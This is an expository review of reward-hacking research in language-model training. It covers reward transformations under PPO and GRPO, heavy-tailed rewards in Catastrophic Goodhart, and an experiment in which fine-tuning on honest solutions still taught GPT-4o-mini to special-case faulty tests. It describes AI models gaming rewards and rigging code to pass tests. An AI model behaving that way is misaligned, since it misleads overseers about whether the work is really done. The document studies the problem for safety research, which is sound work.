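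The sigmoid versions are only ranking-equivalent to the original, because they keep the order of the responses to a prompt but compress the gaps between high scores. Raising a response from the reference level to 2 points above it adds 0.38 to σ(r − r_ref), while raising it from 4 to 6 points above adds only 0.016. Clipping removes the gaps entirely among scores above its upper limit and among scores below its lower limit. It did not help, perhaps because its upper limit moves with the running mean and so rises as the policy's scores rise. With a fixed ceiling of 5, the policy hacked much less.

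Min-max rescaling may have delayed the hacking more than prevented it. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the min-max policy's win rate declined, while the centred-sigmoid policy's stayed comparatively high and stable. Razin and colleagues' learned rewards produced quick early gains and a later decline, so the results depend on when training stops.

### The critic or the penalty

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic. Large rewards produce high-variance returns, which the critic predicts poorly, and its errors make the policy updates too aggressive. They show that the critic's loss was lower and steadier under the centred sigmoid than under the original scores.

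A lower loss is weak evidence, though. The loss is a squared error, so dividing every reward by 10 divides the loss by 100 even if the critic's relative accuracy is no better. Fu and colleagues' theorem is similarly limited because it bounds the variance of returns by 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their setting of γ = 0.999. By comparison, a score between 0 and 1 that arrives once, at the end, has a variance of at most 0.25, ignoring KL penalties. Poor initialisation doesn't explain the failure of the untransformed reward, because they initialised the critic from the reward model, whose outputs are on the scale of the original scores.

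The strength of the KL penalty could also explain the difference. Their PPO adds the penalty to the reward before it normalises the advantages, so the scale of the score affects the penalty's relative strength. If the highest score so far is 10 points above the lowest, min-max rescaling with a coefficient of 0.005 is equivalent to training on the original scores with a coefficient of 0.05. When the policy finds a new highest score, the range widens, which strengthens the penalty just as hacking begins. Standardising divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the full range, so the penalty is weaker than under min-max rescaling.

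The sigmoid has a similar effect. Its slope is 0.25 at the reference level and about 0.018 at 4 points above it. Compared with using the original scores, the penalty is therefore 4 times as strong relative to a small gain in r at the reference level, and 57 times as strong at the higher level.

Some of Fu and colleagues' results fit this account. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on the original scores lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate. Repeating the min-max run with the coefficient divided by the same factor as the reward could separate the explanations. If severe hacking returned, the penalty would be responsible. If it didn't, the critic would be the better explanation. The published comparison does not include this run.

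Both accounts still give spacing some role. Fu and colleagues also tried a steep sigmoid centred 3 points above the reference level. Like the centred sigmoid, it lies between 0 and 1 and preserves the ranking for a given reference. Its slope at the reference level is only about 0.0004, so the policy improved slowly at first, and it later hacked the reward. Bounding the reward is evidently not enough to prevent hacking. Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly from the starting model's level and then flattens. They found that the reward model's preferences stopped tracking the judge's once the predicted chance of a response beating the reference exceeded about 80 per cent.

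### Other algorithms and other models

In further experiments, Fu and colleagues compared only the original scores and the centred sigmoid, using a dataset of helpful dialogue and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Two of the researchers also judged 200 of the comparisons for the centred-sigmoid policy. One preferred that policy 70 per cent of the time and the other 71.5 per cent, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 per cent.

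Under PPO, the original scores led to hacking in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. In the two larger models, the proxy score then collapsed. This differs from reward hacking because the policy was failing even by the score it was trained on, and unstable updates explain that better than a flaw in the reward model does. The centred sigmoid prevented the collapse in both of these models. With Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which also uses a critic but has no clipping, the original scores caused a collapse in both Gemma models but not in Llama.

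The two rewards produced more similar results under GRPO, which has no critic. Gemma2-2B remained stable under both, and Gemma2-9B hacked both mildly. Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 under the original scores and ended near 0.62 under the centred sigmoid. Fu and colleagues take the smaller difference as support for their account of the critic.

But replacing PPO with GRPO removes the reward's scale as well as the critic, so both explanations predict a weaker effect. Under GRPO, standardised, min-max and original scores would all give nearly the same updates, so any remaining difference between the original scores and the centred sigmoid must come from the spacing between scores. The Llama run also shows that reward hacking can occur without a critic to destabilise the policy.

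Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse under any of these algorithms. With PPO it improved gradually on both rewards, and with GRPO it did slightly better when trained on the original scores, at 0.84 against 0.81. Its PPO runs had the same learning rates and length as the Llama runs that collapsed, so those settings do not explain the difference. Fu and colleagues suspect that earlier training in reasoning made Qwen less sensitive. In a different setting, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned very slowly to exploit flawed coding tasks unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

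Both results suggest that the starting policy affects how readily a model hacks. Fu and colleagues built each reward model from the same base model as the policy, so Qwen may also have trained on a reward that was harder to exploit.

### Heavy tails and cheap hacking

A change of spacing can also determine whether a KL penalty restrains hacking at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider the distribution of scores that the reference model's responses receive. Let F̄(t) be the probability of a score above t. The distribution is *heavy-tailed* if F̄(t) eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential, that is, if

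e^(at) × F̄(t) → ∞ for every a > 0

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen limit. The policy behaves like the reference model almost always, but with a small probability c/t it produces a response that scores above t. These rare responses add at least about c to the average score. The cost in KL is roughly

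(c/t) × log( (c/t) / F̄(t) )

which shrinks to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. The table works this out for c = 10, assuming that ordinary scores are near 0.

| Threshold t | Probability of a score above t | KL if F̄(t) = 1/t³ | KL if F̄(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

As the policy shifts towards rarer and more extreme responses, the penalty for the same gain in average score becomes 60 times smaller with the heavy tail but stays the same with the exponential tail. Equivalently, under a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every β, so no policy maximises the penalised objective.

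Extreme scores are dangerous when they are errors. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as the true utility plus an error. If the utility is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy can grow without limit while the utility stays close to that of the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the utility and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's utility without limit.

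These theorems concern which policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics and that policies with near-zero KL are only one family of high-reward policies.

Kwa and colleagues do not state the following claims about equivalent rewards, which are inferences from their theorems. Multiplying scores by a positive constant, or adding the same offset to the scores of all responses to a prompt, cannot turn a light tail into a heavy one. For a single prompt, ordering-equivalent rewards are therefore either all light-tailed or all heavy-tailed. Ranking-equivalent rewards can differ in this respect. If a reward model's scores follow a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, replacing each score r with eʳ preserves the ranking of the responses but gives a lognormal distribution, which Kwa and colleagues list as heavy-tailed.

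For instance, suppose the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A policy that copies the reference model except for giving a response with a score above 10 once in every 2,200 attempts has a KL divergence of about 0.02. Its average exponentiated reward is at least 10 higher than the reference model's, but its average original score is only about 0.005 higher. With the same KL divergence, a policy that made good responses more likely in general could have raised the average original score by 0.2. Only the exponentiated reward therefore makes it worthwhile to search for very rare, extreme responses. The example assumes that responses with such scores exist, but they may not, because the number of possible responses is finite.

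Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama text were approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed, but the Llama text is more relevant because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy.

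Sampling provides little information about extreme scores, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored about 2.2, and Llama's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average score. That is a large divergence for a small gain, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

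Light tails do not make a reward safe, because policies hacked earlier reward models too. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors and utility are not independent, so responses with large positive errors also tend to be bad. Tails also cannot explain the difference between standardised and min-max scores in Fu and colleagues' experiment, since both are linear in r.

A developer could avoid this problem with a heavy-tailed reward by bounding it, as the sigmoid does. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can introduce a different error. For example, an agent that trades shares should account for rare, enormous gains and losses, but clipping its reward would remove its incentive to do so.

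### Correct labels and more hacking

In their 2025 post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the forum users ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found that hacking can increase even when every label in the training data is correct. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed every test, because it could do so only by treating the faulty case as a special exception.

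Their method has three steps:

1. Generate solutions with a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case its solution. With this prompt, 28 per cent of solutions were hacks.
2. Sample ten solutions per problem, keep honest ones, and filter out any remaining hacks with a language-model judge and manual checks.
3. Fine-tune the model on the honest solutions with the system prompt removed.

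They then tested the model on new problems from the same source, and it hacked significantly more often than before the fine-tuning. As a control, they fine-tuned on honest solutions with the system prompt kept, which reduced hacking. Training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt kept.

The likely cause is the reasoning that precedes each solution. Half of the honest samples mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20 per cent noted that a test was wrong. Fine-tuning makes every token of a sample more probable, including passages where the model considers a special case but then writes correct code. Without the system prompt, nothing in the input explains these passages, so the model learns to produce them unprompted.

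ariana_azarbal and colleagues also tested whether the effect came from hidden statistical traits of GPT-4o-mini's output rather than from its visible reasoning. An effect that came from such traits should not transfer to other models, so they trained several OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training with it, so the visible reasoning accounts for at least part of the effect.

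Readers of the post objected that the comparison with training on hacks is uneven, because that training kept a prompt that gave the model a reason to hack. They also argued that removing hacks from the training data but not from the test creates a shift between the two, even though the problems come from the same source. Filtering may also favour problems on which hacking is awkward, so that the model learns to talk about hacking where it would not hack. Another objection was that the judge could have missed some hacks. The authors replied that they had searched the 146 training samples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They agreed that training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be a valuable further test.

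This experiment uses supervised fine-tuning, and its treatment and control differ in the prompt rather than in how solutions are scored, so it does not compare two rewards. According to the paper, this mechanism is also almost certainly not why current leading models hack. The experiment is relevant because the model moved away from the intended standard even though the labels agreed with that standard on every training sample. A reward that scores only final answers can likewise reinforce whatever reasoning comes with them, since GRPO, for example, gives every token in a response the same advantage.

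### Reward as a source of updates

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, regards the result as support for "Reward is not the optimization target", a 2022 argument that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. Turner's claim, repeated in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, is that "what reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it". Training makes whatever produced a rewarded action more likely to occur again. A robot that earned reward for putting away rubbish may simply have acquired the habit of doing so, although people often speak of trained policies as if they wanted reward. The reward function doesn't determine whether the robot also represents reward and tries to obtain more of it.

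On this view, a developer should ask both which policy a reward ranks highest and which computations it will strengthen during training. Two rewards that rank policies in the same order could strengthen different computations, because a learner trained on one may encounter different situations first, or receive larger updates for different actions, than a learner trained on the other.

One reply is that the idea was less new than Turner suggests. Researchers had long worried about policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons and then behave badly in new situations, and experiments had already produced bad behaviour from correct labels. Turner's side answers that those researchers usually assumed the policy aims to maximise something, whereas a policy can score highly without such an aim.

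Another reply is that the perfect-labels experiment supports a claim about written reasoning, and only indirectly supports Turner's broader claim about the computation inside the network. Few would dispute that training on a piece of written reasoning makes that line of reasoning more common. But an update moves the parameters in whatever direction most easily makes the same tokens more likely, and this could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced them.

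Researchers also disagree about how much the path of training matters in the long run. If a learner explores everything and trains until it can improve no further, the reward's ordering determines how good its final policy must be, regardless of what was reinforced along the way. Turner's argument is strongest when training stops earlier, when several policies tie for best, or when the policy later meets situations that training did not cover. Even then, two proxies can lead to different habits only if they produce different updates. Exact shaping with exact advantages produces identical updates, so the learner would then hack the shaped and unshaped proxies at the same step and in the same way.
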